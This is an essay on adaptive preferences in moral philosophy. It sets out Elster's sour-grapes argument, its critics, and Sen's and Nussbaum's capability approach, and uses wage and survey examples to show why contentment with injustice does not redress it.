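# Adaptive preferences: why contentment with injustice does not redress it, and what this means for satisfaction measures

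## Two ways to raise a satisfaction score

An adaptive preference is a preference that a person has because better options were, or seemed, out of reach. The model case is Aesop's fable in which a fox jumps at a bunch of grapes, can't reach it, and leaves saying the grapes were sour anyway. People do something similar with jobs, schooling, marriages and political rights, and may later tell a survey interviewer that they are satisfied. Philosophers disagree about what that satisfaction is worth, especially when the person went without because somebody treated her unjustly.

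The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes to pose a problem for moral philosophy in a chapter of *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (1982), edited by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams. He asked why the satisfaction of people's wants should be the test of justice if those wants were themselves shaped by what people could not have. Suppose someone keeps the fox off the vine. A utilitarian, who judges a state of affairs by the total welfare in it, would count no loss, because the fox thinks the grapes are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he has given up on getting any, so it is hard to defend keeping him off the vine by citing his opinion. Elster called this shaping of wants adaptive preference formation, and thought it a problem for any theory of justice based on people's wants, utilitarian or not.

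The fable has no wrongdoer, so it is easy to side with the fox. When Elster returned to the subject in his book *Sour Grapes*, which Cambridge University Press put online in 2016, he began with La Fontaine's French version. In it the fox is nearly dead of hunger, and the poet ends by asking whether scorning the grapes wasn't better than complaining. Perhaps it was, since nobody owed the fox any grapes. The case is less simple if someone has fenced off the vine and some of the grapes belong to the fox.

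### What a survey asks

"Satisfaction" covers several things that come apart in cases like these. A preference is a comparison that somebody makes, of the form "A prefers X to Y". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), it concerns value and not matters of fact. That bears on the fox. If he comes to believe that ripe grapes are unripe, he has changed a belief. If he grants that they are ripe and no longer cares for grapes, he has changed a preference, and strictly only this second change is what Elster means by sour grapes. (La Fontaine's fox, who finds the grapes too green, is by Elster's reckoning a case of the first.)

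In the philosophical sense, a desire or preference is satisfied when the thing desired comes about. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, a paper on the version of utilitarianism that aims to fulfill preferences, adds that the person need not know about it or feel anything. If an employer transfers a worker's missing pay, her desire for the money is satisfied even if she hasn't checked her bank account and is as angry as she was yesterday.

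The word "happiness" also has two senses, according to the same encyclopedia's entry *Happiness* (2011). It can mean a life that goes well for the person living it, which is a value judgement, or a state of mind. Some philosophers take the state of mind to be a balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, others a broader emotional condition, and others life satisfaction, a favourable attitude towards one's life as a whole. Life satisfaction is closer to an assessment than to a mood, so an artist who suffers a good deal may still affirm her life wholeheartedly because she does not much mind suffering and cares a great deal about her work.

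Official surveys mostly ask people for a verdict on their lives. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes standard questions for national statistics offices. The main one in its *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", answered on a scale from 0 to 10. Interviewers are instructed that the aim is a considered evaluation, not the respondent's current emotional state. Separate questions cover how happy, worried, calm or sad people felt yesterday. None of these questions covers whether people's desires have come true or what they would want if they had more to choose from.

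The life satisfaction question has spread quickly. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) reports that by 2023 close to 90% of member countries included it or a similar question in nationally representative household surveys, and over half used some measure of subjective wellbeing in a national wellbeing initiative. Subjective wellbeing covers how people feel and how they judge their own lives. The OECD treats it as one component of wellbeing, to be read alongside others such as income, health and safety, so its guidelines don't recommend maximising a single number. Problems arise when a satisfaction metric, meaning any score that measures success by how satisfied people are or say they are, becomes the only objective.

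### Attainment over aspiration

A simple ratio shows how adaptation gets into such a score:

satisfaction = attainment ÷ aspiration

Attainment is what a person has, and aspiration is the level she hopes for. The American psychologist William James related the two in an early account of self-esteem in 1890 (reproduced online by Classics in the History of Psychology). He proposed that self-esteem equals success divided by pretensions, meaning whatever a person has staked herself on being or doing. James had staked himself on psychology, so he was mortified when others knew more of it than he did, but his ignorance of Greek didn't bother him at all.

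William James defined self-esteem as success divided by pretensions, and he saw that one can raise it by lowering the pretensions as well as by increasing the success. He had a good deal of sympathy for lowering them, and thought giving up a pretension was as great a relief as gratifying it. He mentions a man who lost all his money in the American Civil War, rolled in the dust, and said he had not felt so free since he was born. He also quotes Thomas Carlyle's advice: "Make thy claim of wages a zero". A claim of exactly zero would leave nothing to divide by, but as the claim shrinks towards zero, the score rises without limit, however small the pay.

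James did have a reservation about the Stoics, the ancient school that taught people to stop counting on anything outside their own power. He wrote that a Stoic who cannot have some good is sorely tempted to deny that it is a good at all, like the fox who called the grapes sour when he couldn't reach them.

The ratio is a crude picture of how people judge their lives. Lives have many sides, and a person may have no settled way of adding them up, so it can be arbitrary whether she calls her life a four or a seven, as the encyclopedia's *Happiness* points out. She also has to decide what counts as a good enough life, which may differ from the life she aspires to. Aspirations also shift as circumstances change. Elster cites *The American Soldier*, a 1940s study of the US Army, which found more frustration over promotion in the branches where the chances of promotion were better. One explanation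 is that good prospects made the soldiers' hopes rise faster than their rank. The ratio can accommodate such a rise in hopes, but it cannot predict one.

Suppose an employer owes a worker a wage of 100 but pays her 60. She aspires to the full 100, so her score is 60/100, or 0.6. The difficulty is that her score would rise to 1.0 if the employer started paying her 100, but also if the employer kept paying her 60 and she came to aspire to no more than that.

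| Situation | Owed | Paid | Aspiration | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 60 | 100 | 0.6 |
| Employer pays in full | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Worker lowers her aspiration | 100 | 60 | 60 | 1.0 |
| Each side moves halfway | 100 | 80 | 80 | 1.0 |
| Worker's aspiration overshoots | 100 | 60 | 50 | 1.2 |

Someone whose only goal is the score will take whichever route costs less. Paying in full costs 40 per worker. Suppose a campaign of posters and pep talks could lower a worker's aspiration to 60 at a cost of 5. A budget of 1,000 would then bring 25 workers to a score of 1.0 by the first route and 200 by the second. A manager could order the posters without wishing the workers any harm, simply because they meet the target for less money.

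The last row of the table illustrates Elster's remark that sour grapes tends to overshoot, leaving people with wants more modest than their circumstances require. A worker paid 60 who has come to hope for only 50 scores 1.2, higher than a colleague who is paid everything the employer owes. A scale with a ceiling would remove this gap, but the underpaid worker would still score as high as the colleague.

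The table includes what the employer owes, but the formula does not. The score reflected the injustice at the start only because the worker happened to aspire to exactly what she was due. Had she grown up expecting 60, the score would have been perfect from her first day, with the same 40 missing from her pay. In their introduction to the 1982 collection, Sen and Williams describe a moral principle as a requirement to leave certain kinds of information out of account. They complain that utilitarianism leaves out far too much, partly because of its welfarism, the view that states of affairs should be judged only by the welfare of the people in them. The wage ratio is a small example of the same problem, since it leaves out what the worker is owed.

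The score also does not show why the worker's aspiration fell. Her employer may have persuaded her to expect less. She may have trained herself to want less, as a Stoic would, which Elster calls character planning. Or her wish for more may have faded without her noticing, which is sour grapes proper. All three end at 60/60. Elster concedes that even a perfect hedonometer, an imaginary instrument for measuring pleasure, might not distinguish resigned satisfaction from any other kind. Isaiah Berlin had raised the same problem in political philosophy. In a passage that Elster quotes, he objected that if freedom were the satisfaction of desires, he could make people freer by conditioning them out of whatever desires he had decided not to satisfy.

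### Three questions about the contented worker

People who argue about adaptive preferences often seem to be answering different questions. One is whether the worker at 60/60 is well off, another is whether the wrong against her still stands, and a third is whether her score is evidence of either. An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others.

Whether she is well off depends on what wellbeing is. The Stanford encyclopedia's *Well-Being* uses the word to mean what is ultimately good for a person, and sorts the theories into three families. For hedonists, wellbeing depends on how pleasant her life is, so she is as well off as the fully paid worker if her days feel as good. For desire theorists, it depends on whether she gets what she wants. She now wants 60 and gets it, though many desire theorists would ask what she would want with better information. Objective list theorists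 hold that some things are good for people whatever their attitudes, and they can say that she lacks some of them. The dispute is largely about subjectivism about welfare, the view that what is good for a person depends on their own attitudes.

Whether the wrong still stands depends on what the employer owes. A rich landlord still has a claim against a tenant who never pays, while the fox may be starving without anyone having wronged him. Redress means putting a wrong right by ending it, giving what was owed and acknowledging the claim of the person wronged. For the worker, that would be the full wage from now on, the arrears, and an admission that the money was hers. A lower aspiration provides none of these. Sen and Williams suggest that it does not remove the need for them either, writing that a fair deal may be important to someone who does not specifically desire one, though some would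 disagree.

The question about evidence would remain even if everybody agreed on the other two. A high average in some country could mean that life there is good or, as *Happiness* notes, that people there have extremely low standards. The entry also describes a cancer patient who is more satisfied with his life than he was before the diagnosis, because he has come to prize fortitude and gratitude, but who would say he is worse off. His answer to the satisfaction question is sincere but a bad guide to how well he thinks he is doing. The problem also affects ordinary statistical practice. The OECD recommends publishing the share of people who answer 4 or lower as the share with low life satisfaction. A person can leave that group because her pay rose or because she now hopes for less, and the published figure falls by the same amount in either case.

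Elster holds that wants which come from resignation are not fully the person's own, so satisfying them counts for less. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum hold that contentment is poor evidence of how deprived people are faring, and that one should look instead at what they are able to do and be. Others, with the imagined case of a happy slave in mind, argue that a victim's contentment, however real, does not cancel the wrong. Defenders of adaptation reply that peace of mind is a real gain to the person who has it, wherever it came from. Some critics reject the diagnosis of adaptive preferences itself, which they think insults people who have chosen sensibly among bad options. Nearly everyone in the debate assumes that deprived people do become content, a factual claim that philosophy cannot settle.

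## The view that resigned desires are not the person's own

Elster objected to how the fox who gives up on the grapes becomes content, though he never denied that the fox may be perfectly content. In his chapter for Sen and Williams' collection, he argued that wants that come from unnoticed resignation lack autonomy. Autonomy means governing one's life by desires that are one's own, though philosophers disagree about what makes a desire one's own. Elster treats autonomy and satisfaction as separate goods, so a change that increases one can reduce the other, and he thought autonomy should sometimes take priority.

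### Five processes that resemble sour grapes

Elster first distinguished sour grapes from five other processes with similar causes or results, because he objected to only some of them.

Elster first distinguished adaptation from learning. A farm labourer earns less than a factory worker but would rather stay in the country. Sen had suggested that this reluctance should count for less if the labourer's tastes would change once he moved. Elster replied that it matters why they would change. The labourer may learn what city life has to offer, or he may simply get used to it. One way to tell is to send him back to the country and see whether he still prefers the city, as he would if he had learned something, or gradually comes to prefer the country again. Adaptation can be reversed in this way and learning generally can't, although Elster admitted that the test is imperfect because some addictions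 are irreversible too. He thought a government should give weight to the preferences of people who have tried both lives. But he also thought that raising everyone in the countryside every second year would leave them with less character, even though they would make better-informed choices.

In precommitment, people restrict their own options because of what they already want, whereas in sour grapes the restriction comes first and shapes what they want. Some couples marry partly as a precommitment, to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. Others refuse to marry because they want to be sure their love doesn't depend on a lack of alternatives. They have a point, since a couple who married as a precommitment may still be fond of each other years later only because leaving is difficult.

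A missed promotion illustrates two more of the contrasts. Someone passed over may tell herself that her superiors fear her ability, which is wishful thinking, a mistake about the facts. If she decides instead that the top job isn't worth having, that is sour grapes. Or she may deliberately rearrange her life to enjoy the leisure that a lesser job allows, which is character planning. A character planner acts on a second-order desire, a desire about what to desire, whereas adaptation works more like a drive.

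Elster thought that the planner also tends to end up happier. She usually raises her opinion of what she has, while people with sour grapes lower their opinion of what they can't get. A man in a mediocre marriage can cultivate his wife's good points or dwell on the defects of the women who rejected him. Both will reduce his frustration, but only cultivating his wife's good points gives him more to enjoy.

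The remaining contrast is with manipulation. Adaptation arises within the person, while manipulation is somebody else's work.

### Whether rulers can make their subjects content

The political theorist Steven Lukes, whom Elster quotes, asked whether the supreme exercise of power isn't to give people the desires you want them to have. Elster thought the passage could mean either that rulers deliberately make their subjects content, or only that their subjects' contentment happens to suit them.

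Elster rejected the first claim, following the historian Paul Veyne, who had studied authority in classical antiquity. He wrote that rulers' behavior can lead their subjects to accept them, but only if the rulers aren't trying to achieve this. He classed the subjects' inner states as "essentially byproducts", side effects that elude anyone who aims at them directly, as when someone orders another person to be spontaneous. He also denied that the benefit to the rulers explains the contentment. He argued instead that the subjects find constant frustration intolerable and get relief by wanting less. He added that they may well invent an ideology that justifies their oppression, but this doesn't mean that they invented the oppression.

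If Veyne is right, the manager who put up posters to lower her workers' hopes would probably fail, while one who never mentioned pay might find that her workers stopped thinking about it. But his claim probably doesn't hold everywhere. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum quotes John Stuart Mill accusing men of doing to women roughly what Veyne thought rulers couldn't do to subjects. According to Mill, men wanted willing favourites as well as obedient servants, and so they "turned the whole force of education to effect their purpose". Veyne's claim is probably weakest when applied to upbringing, because an adult can notice a propagandist and resist him, but a small child has few settled wants with which to resist an upbringing.

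Elster condemned manipulation separately, in a single sentence. He wrote that deliberately shaping other people's wants is wrong "out of hand" because it violates their autonomy, and possibly because it harms their welfare too. That judgment doesn't depend on his theory of sour grapes, which is for cases in which nobody has deliberately shaped the person's wants.

### Two signs of an adapted want

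Elster admitted that he couldn't define an autonomous want. He could list many ways wants go wrong, but he wasn't confident that the remaining wants would be autonomous. So he settled for signs that would at least rule out adaptation.

One sign that a desire is a person's own is that she is free to do otherwise. Suppose a woman wants to stay at home with her children. If she knows she is free to stay at home or not, a lack of alternatives cannot explain her wish, though some other disreputable process might. If the law forbids her to take a job, her wish could still be her own, but it could also be an adjustment to the law. Elster would then look at what else she wants. If she also wants to vote and to own property, and can do neither, her wants are evidently not limited to what she is allowed, which is some reason to trust her wish to stay at home as well.

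This test suits freedom better than welfare, because people can nearly always decline to consume something, and being able to decline it doesn't make it more enjoyable. A rule of thumb about the feasible set, the options open to a person, still applies to welfare. The smaller the set, and the more closely her wants fit within it, the more likely it is that the set has shaped her wants. By this rule, a perfect satisfaction score from someone with very few options deserves more suspicion than the same score from someone with many.

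The other sign is more formal and needs two observations. Let P₁ stand for a person's strict preferences when one set of options is open to her, and P₂ for her strict preferences when a different set is open. Elster proposed, "quite tentatively", that if her preferences are autonomous there should be no pair of options x and y for which

x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

A person may become indifferent between things she used to rank, or begin to rank things she used to be indifferent between, but she may not reverse a ranking. When the fox walks away from the grapes, he has no reason to start preferring strawberries to raspberries if he used to prefer raspberries. He might stop making fine distinctions among fruits he can no longer get, or start making them among fruits that have just come within reach, without reversing any preference.

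Elster applied the condition to a man in a concentration camp. As a free civilian, the man would most like to remain one, and he would rather be a prisoner in a camp than a guard. Then he is sent to a camp, where he can only be a prisoner or a guard, and he comes to rank guard first, free civilian second and prisoner last. He now prefers being a guard to being a prisoner, and even to being free, which reverses two of his three original preferences. If he had become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment while still ranking guard last, Elster would have credited him with "a truly Stoic mastery of self".

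The condition is not conclusive, because a reversal of preferences doesn't by itself prove that resignation caused it. A man may come to rank imprisonment last because he has found out what it is like, which would be learning, and Elster approves of that. His new preference for guarding over freedom is harder to explain as learning, because he knew what freedom was like before he lost it. A reversal is still a reason to look into how someone's preferences changed.

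### The Industrial Revolution

Elster applied his account to the question of whether the Industrial Revolution in Britain was a good thing. Historians had debated changes in wages, mortality and employment between 1750 and 1850. Elster replied that anyone who cares about welfare must also ask what happened to people's wants, because these might have risen faster than the means to satisfy them.

Elster imagined three societies: a pre-industrial one (x), the industrial society that actually replaced it (y), and an industrial society that shares its benefits more widely (z). People want different things before and after industrialisation. He stated his assumptions without giving numbers, but the following totals of satisfaction fit them.

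| Society | Total by pre-industrial wants | Total by industrial wants |
|---|---|---|
| x: pre-industrial | 100 | 50 |
| y: industrial, as it came about | 80 | 90 |
| z: industrial, benefits more widely shared | 70 | 95 |

Before industrialisation, people live in state x with pre-industrial wants. Their total satisfaction is 100, and given those wants they could not do better. Afterwards they live in state y with industrial wants, and their total is 90. They would like to have z. They are less satisfied than their grandparents were, but going back to x would make them miserable, because with their new wants it would give them a total of only 50. Elster thought this story was plausible enough.

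An ordinal utilitarian, who thinks one can rank people's options but can't add up their satisfaction, can't tell from this table which option is best. Under their old wants, people rank x above y and y above z, and under their new wants they rank them in exactly the opposite order. Knowing that 100 is more than 90 doesn't help, because an ordinal utilitarian doesn't treat these numbers as comparable amounts. Elster counted this as a serious failing, since a theory of justice ought to help people choose in important cases.

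A cardinal utilitarian, who adds up satisfaction, judges x better than y because people in x have a total of 100 and people in y have 90. With these particular numbers, he also judges x better than the fairer society z, which has a total of 95. He must therefore regret industrialisation, and would still regret it if its benefits were shared more fairly.

Elster found this unacceptable. The wants of people in y no longer simply reflect the little they had, which he called a release from adaptive preferences, but the table doesn't record this change. The utilitarian would have to prefer x even if the total in y were 99.9. Elster didn't believe that the smallest loss of welfare could always outweigh the largest gain in autonomy. He quoted Friedrich Engels, who conceded that pre-industrial life was cosy but thought it unworthy of human beings.

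If total satisfaction were all that mattered, a sufficiently pleasant drug could make up for the loss of 10 points in y without changing anything else about the society. Elster wrote that we don't want to solve social problems by issuing "vast doses of tranquillisers", and that we don't want people to tranquillise themselves by adapting their preferences either. A convinced utilitarian could reply that there is nothing wrong with a tranquilliser that has no side effects. Elster had no proof against this reply and relied on moral intuition. He admitted that nobody properly understands what role intuitions should play, but he didn't see how a theory of justice could do without them.

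Elster claimed that people may have good reason to put up with more frustration than makes them happiest if their autonomy requires it. A utilitarian could accept that happy people usually want a few things they haven't got, but would aim for whatever amount of frustration makes people happiest. Elster was not praising frustration or endless consumption. He accepted that the pursuit of material goods can become an addiction, though he thought the early stages of industrialisation were nowhere near that point.

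Elster also described counteradaptive preferences, in which people want things because they can't have them. In an example from von Weizsäcker, a person always craves whatever is new. In Elster's version, he has two goods and always wants more of the scarcer one. He starts with ½ of one good and 1½ of the other, then accepts in turn ¾ and ½, ¼ and ¾, and ⅜ and ¼. Each exchange looks like an improvement because it gives him 50% more of the good he had less of, but his total holding falls from 2 to ⅝. Curing him of this craving would make him both freer and better off, whereas someone cured of sour grapes may be freer but worse off. Elster therefore thought adaptive preferences were the harder problem for ethics.

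### The gap in the argument

Elster himself pointed out a weakness in the example. He needed the dissatisfaction in y to come from larger wants, but some of it might come from false hopes, as with the soldiers who grew frustrated where promotion was common. A utilitarian can reasonably disregard disappointment that depends on an irrational belief. Suppose that false hopes lowered the total in y by 15 points. With realistic expectations the total would have been 105, and the utilitarian could welcome the Industrial Revolution without appealing to autonomy. The two causes are also hard to separate, because people want advancement more when they think it likely, and wanting it makes them think it more likely.

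Elster replied first that whether we accept a moral theory shouldn't depend on a question of historical fact like this one, and second that even people who know their chances are modest can be acutely dissatisfied. He had "less than perfect confidence" in both replies, and left readers to judge how much the gap mattered. The first reply seems stronger than he allowed. If the objection is that utilitarians give the wrong verdict whenever wants grow and satisfaction falls, an invented society with no false hopes is as good an example as Britain. But the argument then depends entirely on whether one shares Elster's reaction to the invented society.

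Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, raised a different problem. The people in the example prefer x to y at the start and y to x at the end, which is the reversal that Elster's formal condition forbids. So Elster's leading case of a gain in autonomy fails his own test of autonomy. He has a partial defence. If the old contentment was the adapted state, one would expect people's preferences to reverse when they lost it. But a reversal looks the same in either direction, so it can't show which preferences were adapted. For that Elster has to rely on the other sign, that people in y want z, which is beyond their reach.

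Mongin also doubted whether villagers could have had any view of a factory society that none of them had seen, and thought Elster was crediting them with a premonition. His objection casts doubt on the 80 and the 70 in the table, and on the ordinal utilitarian's deadlock, which requires the villagers to have ranked y below x. It does not affect Elster's argument against adding up satisfaction, which requires only the 100 and the 90.

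### Flying and opera

As a child, Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. She also mentions the childish wish to fly like a bird. People drop such wishes when they find they can't fulfil them, usually without planning to. This has the same structure as the fable, but Nussbaum sees nothing wrong with it, since we are probably better off not pining after wings. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued that it is rational to envy birds. Nussbaum can accept this, because she claims only that giving up the wish needn't be bad.

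Elster could reply that he never claimed losing a want is always worse, all things considered, and that he accepted that it relieves frustration. He could add that Nussbaum thinks every autonomous want requires freedom to do otherwise, whereas he used that freedom to rule out adaptation and allowed other evidence where it was missing. Still, it is hard to believe that an adult who no longer wishes to fly has lost much autonomy, or much of anything else. If Elster agrees, he has to explain why a medieval peasant who never aspires to political equality has lost something important.

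Nussbaum's explanation is that people have a right to political equality but no right to fly. In her view, the problem with the peasant's resignation is what he has resigned himself to, and information about his psychology can't reveal that. Identifying the problem requires a theory of what people are entitled to, which Elster doesn't supply.

### Colburn's repair

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agreed with Elster's conclusion but thought the argument for it was circular. In his 1983 book, Elster treated autonomy as a "mere residual", whatever is left after setting aside the wants that arise in bad ways, including sour grapes. He therefore can't explain what is bad about sour grapes by saying that it undermines autonomy.

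The same vagueness makes it hard to distinguish the fox from the Stoic. Both change what they want because of what they can't have, but Elster approves only of the Stoic. Colburn found three possible ways to distinguish them in Elster's writing and rejected all three as they stood. Elster calls adaptation a causal process, but the Stoic's character planning presumably has causes too. He says adaptation is unconscious, but so is getting hungry, and nobody thinks hunger threatens autonomy. And he says planners act on higher-order desires. Colburn answers this with the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who has learned from childhood to be obedient. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she has a strong higher-order desire to be rid of such disobedient wants. If the higher-order desire wins, she will wash the dishes contentedly, but it would be odd to say this makes her more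 autonomous. The higher-order desire may itself be an adaptation to a society with little room for independent women.

Colburn therefore began by defining autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. People decide for themselves if they would endorse their values on reflection, and if nothing undermines the independence of that reflection. Covert influence undermines that independence. An influence on someone's commitments is covert if it can explain them only by staying hidden from her.

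Colburn borrowed an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and in the interval the audience wants ice cream. Each of them would say that ice cream is delicious, but the real explanation is the hidden frames. If they find out, some will think of other reasons for wanting ice cream, and others will come to see the desire as an alien craving. The original explanation will no longer be enough in either case. According to Colburn, the fox is in the same position. He can't sincerely explain his indifference by saying that the grapes are sour while knowing that he thinks so only because he can't reach them, whereas a Stoic can know exactly why he is changing his desires and still go on changing them.

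Colburn's test removes the circularity, and it also deals with Nussbaum's opera singer, who can say openly that she gave up because she wasn't going to succeed. But many deprived people could say something similar. The underpaid worker in the wage example may explain openly that she stopped hoping for her full pay because hoping did no good. Nothing about this is covert, so the test gives no reason to distrust her contentment, even though her employer still owes her the money.

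### Desires that replace nothing

Elster describes adaptation as relief from frustration, as when the fox stops wanting the grapes he can't reach, so it requires an earlier desire. Many deprived people never had one. A girl who grows up where no girl has ever gone to school may never have wanted to go, so she has no desire to give up. Nussbaum notes that Sen counts such lifelong habituation as adaptation, and she thinks it accounts for most of the interesting cases involving women. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* likewise treats Elster's sour grapes as one type of adaptation among others.

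Elster's main example is arguably like the girl's case, not the fox's. Most people in pre-industrial Britain had grown up with that way of life. They hadn't first longed for industrial incomes and then talked themselves out of wanting them, so it isn't obvious what frustration their contentment could have relieved.

At the end of his chapter, Elster concluded that "ethics needs history", because two wants can look alike today but have come about differently. The philosopher John Christman has developed a theory of autonomy along these lines. In the original 1991 version, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, someone is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted had she attended. Her reflection must also be uninhibited, minimally rational and free of self-deception. The fox plausibly fails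 this test, because he would have to deceive himself to watch the process without objecting. The girl is harder to classify. She was too young to resist when her outlook began to form, and her upbringing has also shaped the judgement she would use to decide whether to resist it now.

Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, sets out Christman's later version, from 2009. On this version, a person is autonomous if she is competent and wouldn't be alienated from her basic values if she reflected on them now, without distortion, knowing how she came to have them. Being alienated from them means feeling and judging that they have no place in an acceptable story of her life. Quante complains that it isn't clear how alienated someone must be to fail this condition. If only deep alienation counts, the condition is too weak, because it excludes very few people. The girl could grow up, learn exactly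 why she never wanted an education, and approve of the whole arrangement. Christman can't easily demand deeper reflection either. In *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he worries that accounts like his already seem to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

Her case is also a problem for Colburn's test. If her parents told her openly that school isn't for girls, and she can repeat their reasons, nobody has influenced her covertly. Colburn claims only that covert influence destroys independence. He leaves open whether other things do too, but doesn't say what they might be.

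Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, holds that an adaptive preference lacks autonomy only when injustice has causally shaped it, and he thinks this lack of autonomy weakens the moral force of any consent based on the preference. Unlike Christman, he thinks a person can be alienated without feeling alienated. His account covers the girl, whether or not she minds or ever wanted anything else, and excludes people who have merely stopped wishing they could fly. It also implies that two women could give up the same ambition in the same frame of mind and differ in autonomy, because an unjust law stopped one and bad luck stopped the other. Enoch can accept that, but he then has to know what justice requires before he can tell which woman lacks autonomy, so he can't use her lack of autonomy to establish that anyone treated her unjustly.

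## The view that contentment is poor evidence of how deprived people fare

If a girl has never wanted to go to school, it is hard to say whether her outlook is her own. Amartya Sen would ask instead whether she can read and, if she can't, whether anyone gave her a chance to learn. Nobody could infer either answer from her contentment, even if it is as much her own as anyone else's.

Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, imagined a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but satisfied with his lot because of religion, political propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen couldn't believe that such a man was doing well just because he felt satisfied. He counted happiness among the things that make a life good, but he objected to treating it as the only one.

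### Functionings and capabilities

Sen's alternative is the capability approach, which judges how people fare by what they can do and be. In a definition that appears in Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development*, he used "functionings" for the living conditions people can achieve and "capabilities" for their ability to achieve them. *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987) gives the examples of being well nourished, avoiding preventable illness and death, reading and writing, taking part in the life of the community, and appearing in public without shame.

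A capability is a real opportunity, whether or not the person takes it up. A woman who fasts for religious reasons may eat as little as a woman who has no food, but she could eat if she chose. A government that cared only about functionings would have some reason to make her eat, while one that cared about capabilities would make sure that both women could get food and then leave the fasting woman alone. According to Frontline, sympathetic critics such as Cohen complained that Sen sometimes used "capabilities" for what people had actually attained.

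A welfarist thinks hunger is bad because hungry people are unhappy or don't get what they want. Sen thought a person's lack of enough food matters in itself. In a passage Nussbaum quotes in *Women and Human Development*, he denied that it is "made important only because he or she incurs dissatisfaction". So two people who are equally satisfied can have very different standards of living.

A drawback of this approach is that there are several things to measure and no obvious way to add them up. Sen's rule for the easy cases is that one life is better than another if it contains more of some valuable thing and no less of any other. A woman who can read therefore has a higher standard of living than a woman who can't, if they are otherwise alike. But if the woman who can't read is better fed, the rule doesn't rank them until somebody decides how much reading matters compared with food. Satisfaction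 scores are appealing partly because they never leave two people unranked.

### How adaptation hides a loss

Sen argues against relying on satisfaction because people can adapt to deprivation. When they have long gone without something and see no prospect of change, it makes sense for them to limit their desires to what seems feasible, because this saves them from disappointment. They then complain less, and measuring welfare by happiness or fulfilled desires makes their large loss look small. People who haven't adapted still complain about what they lack, so they look worse off, and a government that relies on the measure will tend to help them first.

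Suppose two villages have no clean water. Upper village lost its supply last year, and its people rate their lives at 4 out of 10. Lower village never had a supply, and its people rate theirs at 7. A new pipe would raise the score to 6 in Upper village and to 8 in Lower village. A government that bases its decision on satisfaction scores would send the pipe to Upper village, where the score is lower and the gain is larger, even if the water would prevent just as much disease in Lower village.

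The result depends on the size of the gains, because a utilitarian helps whoever would gain most, even if others are less satisfied now. Sen also wrote that deprived people tend to take pleasure in small mercies. If a tap delighted the people of Lower village so much that their score rose from 7 to 10, a utilitarian would send the pipe to them. So for Sen's argument to work against utilitarians, adaptation has to reduce how much people would enjoy the missing good, as well as how much they complain about not having it. That is plausible for something people have stopped wanting, such as an education, but less plausible for a tap.

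The argument is stronger when a satisfaction score can mislead even by the person's own standards. Sen pointed out that someone can still value something she lacks but have learned to be happy without it. Suppose an employer pays a worker 100 one year and 60 the next, and in the second year she is more easily satisfied at any level of pay.

| Wage | Her satisfaction in year 1 | Her satisfaction in year 2 |
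|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 9 |
| 60 | 5 | 8 |

Her score rises from 7 to 8 when her employer cuts her pay, although in either year she would rather have 100. Writing U₁ and U₂ for her satisfaction in the two years, the order is

U₂(100) > U₂(60) > U₁(100) > U₁(60).

Sen described this pattern with the years reversed to show that economists had conflated two ideas. The worker is better off in year 2 if satisfaction itself has value, but she was better off in year 1 if satisfaction is only a guide to which wage she values more.

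This example relies on her own ranking of the two wages, not on anybody else's view of what is good for her. But this reasoning applies only to people who still value what they lack. The fox has stopped valuing the grapes, and the girl never valued school. To criticise their contentment, Sen has to claim that what they lack is valuable whether they think so or not.

Sen also thought that contentment can help to cause deprivation. He described a family as people who all gain by cooperating but must divide the gains. Other things being equal, a member will get a worse deal if she gives little weight to her own wellbeing, if the others undervalue her work, or if she would be in serious trouble if the family broke up. A wife who thinks only of the family's welfare may therefore end up with less food and medical care than her husband and see nothing to complain about. Sen wrote that inequalities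 often survive by "making allies out of the deprived". Some writers had concluded that the idea of personal welfare doesn't apply to rural Indian women who can only answer questions about it by describing how their families are doing. Sen replied that illness and undernourishment are bad for a woman whether or not she thinks of her welfare as separate from her family's.

In 1987 Amartya Sen calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women if it had had as many women per man as Africa. He could find this evidence of deprivation without asking women how satisfied they were. Deaths are a crude measure, though, and would miss the deprivation of a woman who lives to 80 without ever learning to read.

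### Widows and widowers near Calcutta

Sen also drew on a survey from 1944, just after the great Bengal famine, in which researchers from the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health asked people in an area near Calcutta about their health. *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal, 1949) appears to be the institute's report on this survey. According to Nussbaum, 45.6% of the widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of the widows. None of the widows chose "indifferent", which Sen considered the more subjective of the two answers.

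Widows in India tend to be especially short of food and health care, so one would have expected them to give the worse ratings. Sen concluded that people who quietly accept deprivation express less dissatisfaction with it, and that utilitarians build this distortion into their calculations.

The gap is very large, but it is hard to know what caused it. Nussbaum reports what widows in general tend to lack, but gives no medical findings for these widows. The two groups may have differed in age, and a famine may have killed the sickest widows before the interviews. Some widows may have known they were ill but not wanted to tell an official. Nussbaum also gives a single figure for the widowers' two answers, so one can't tell whether the men were more likely to call themselves ill or only more likely to call their health indifferent.

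The men's answers also need explaining. Nussbaum remarks that privileged people get used to being looked after, and may be unusually discontented when they lose the person who looked after them, as widowers have. So the widows may have understated their ill health, the widowers may have exaggerated theirs, or both.

Even if every widow believed what she said, she was rating her health, not her life as a whole. Someone can think her health is fine and still be miserable. So the survey is some evidence that deprived people underreport a particular problem, but not that the widows were content.

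### Kerala and Bihar

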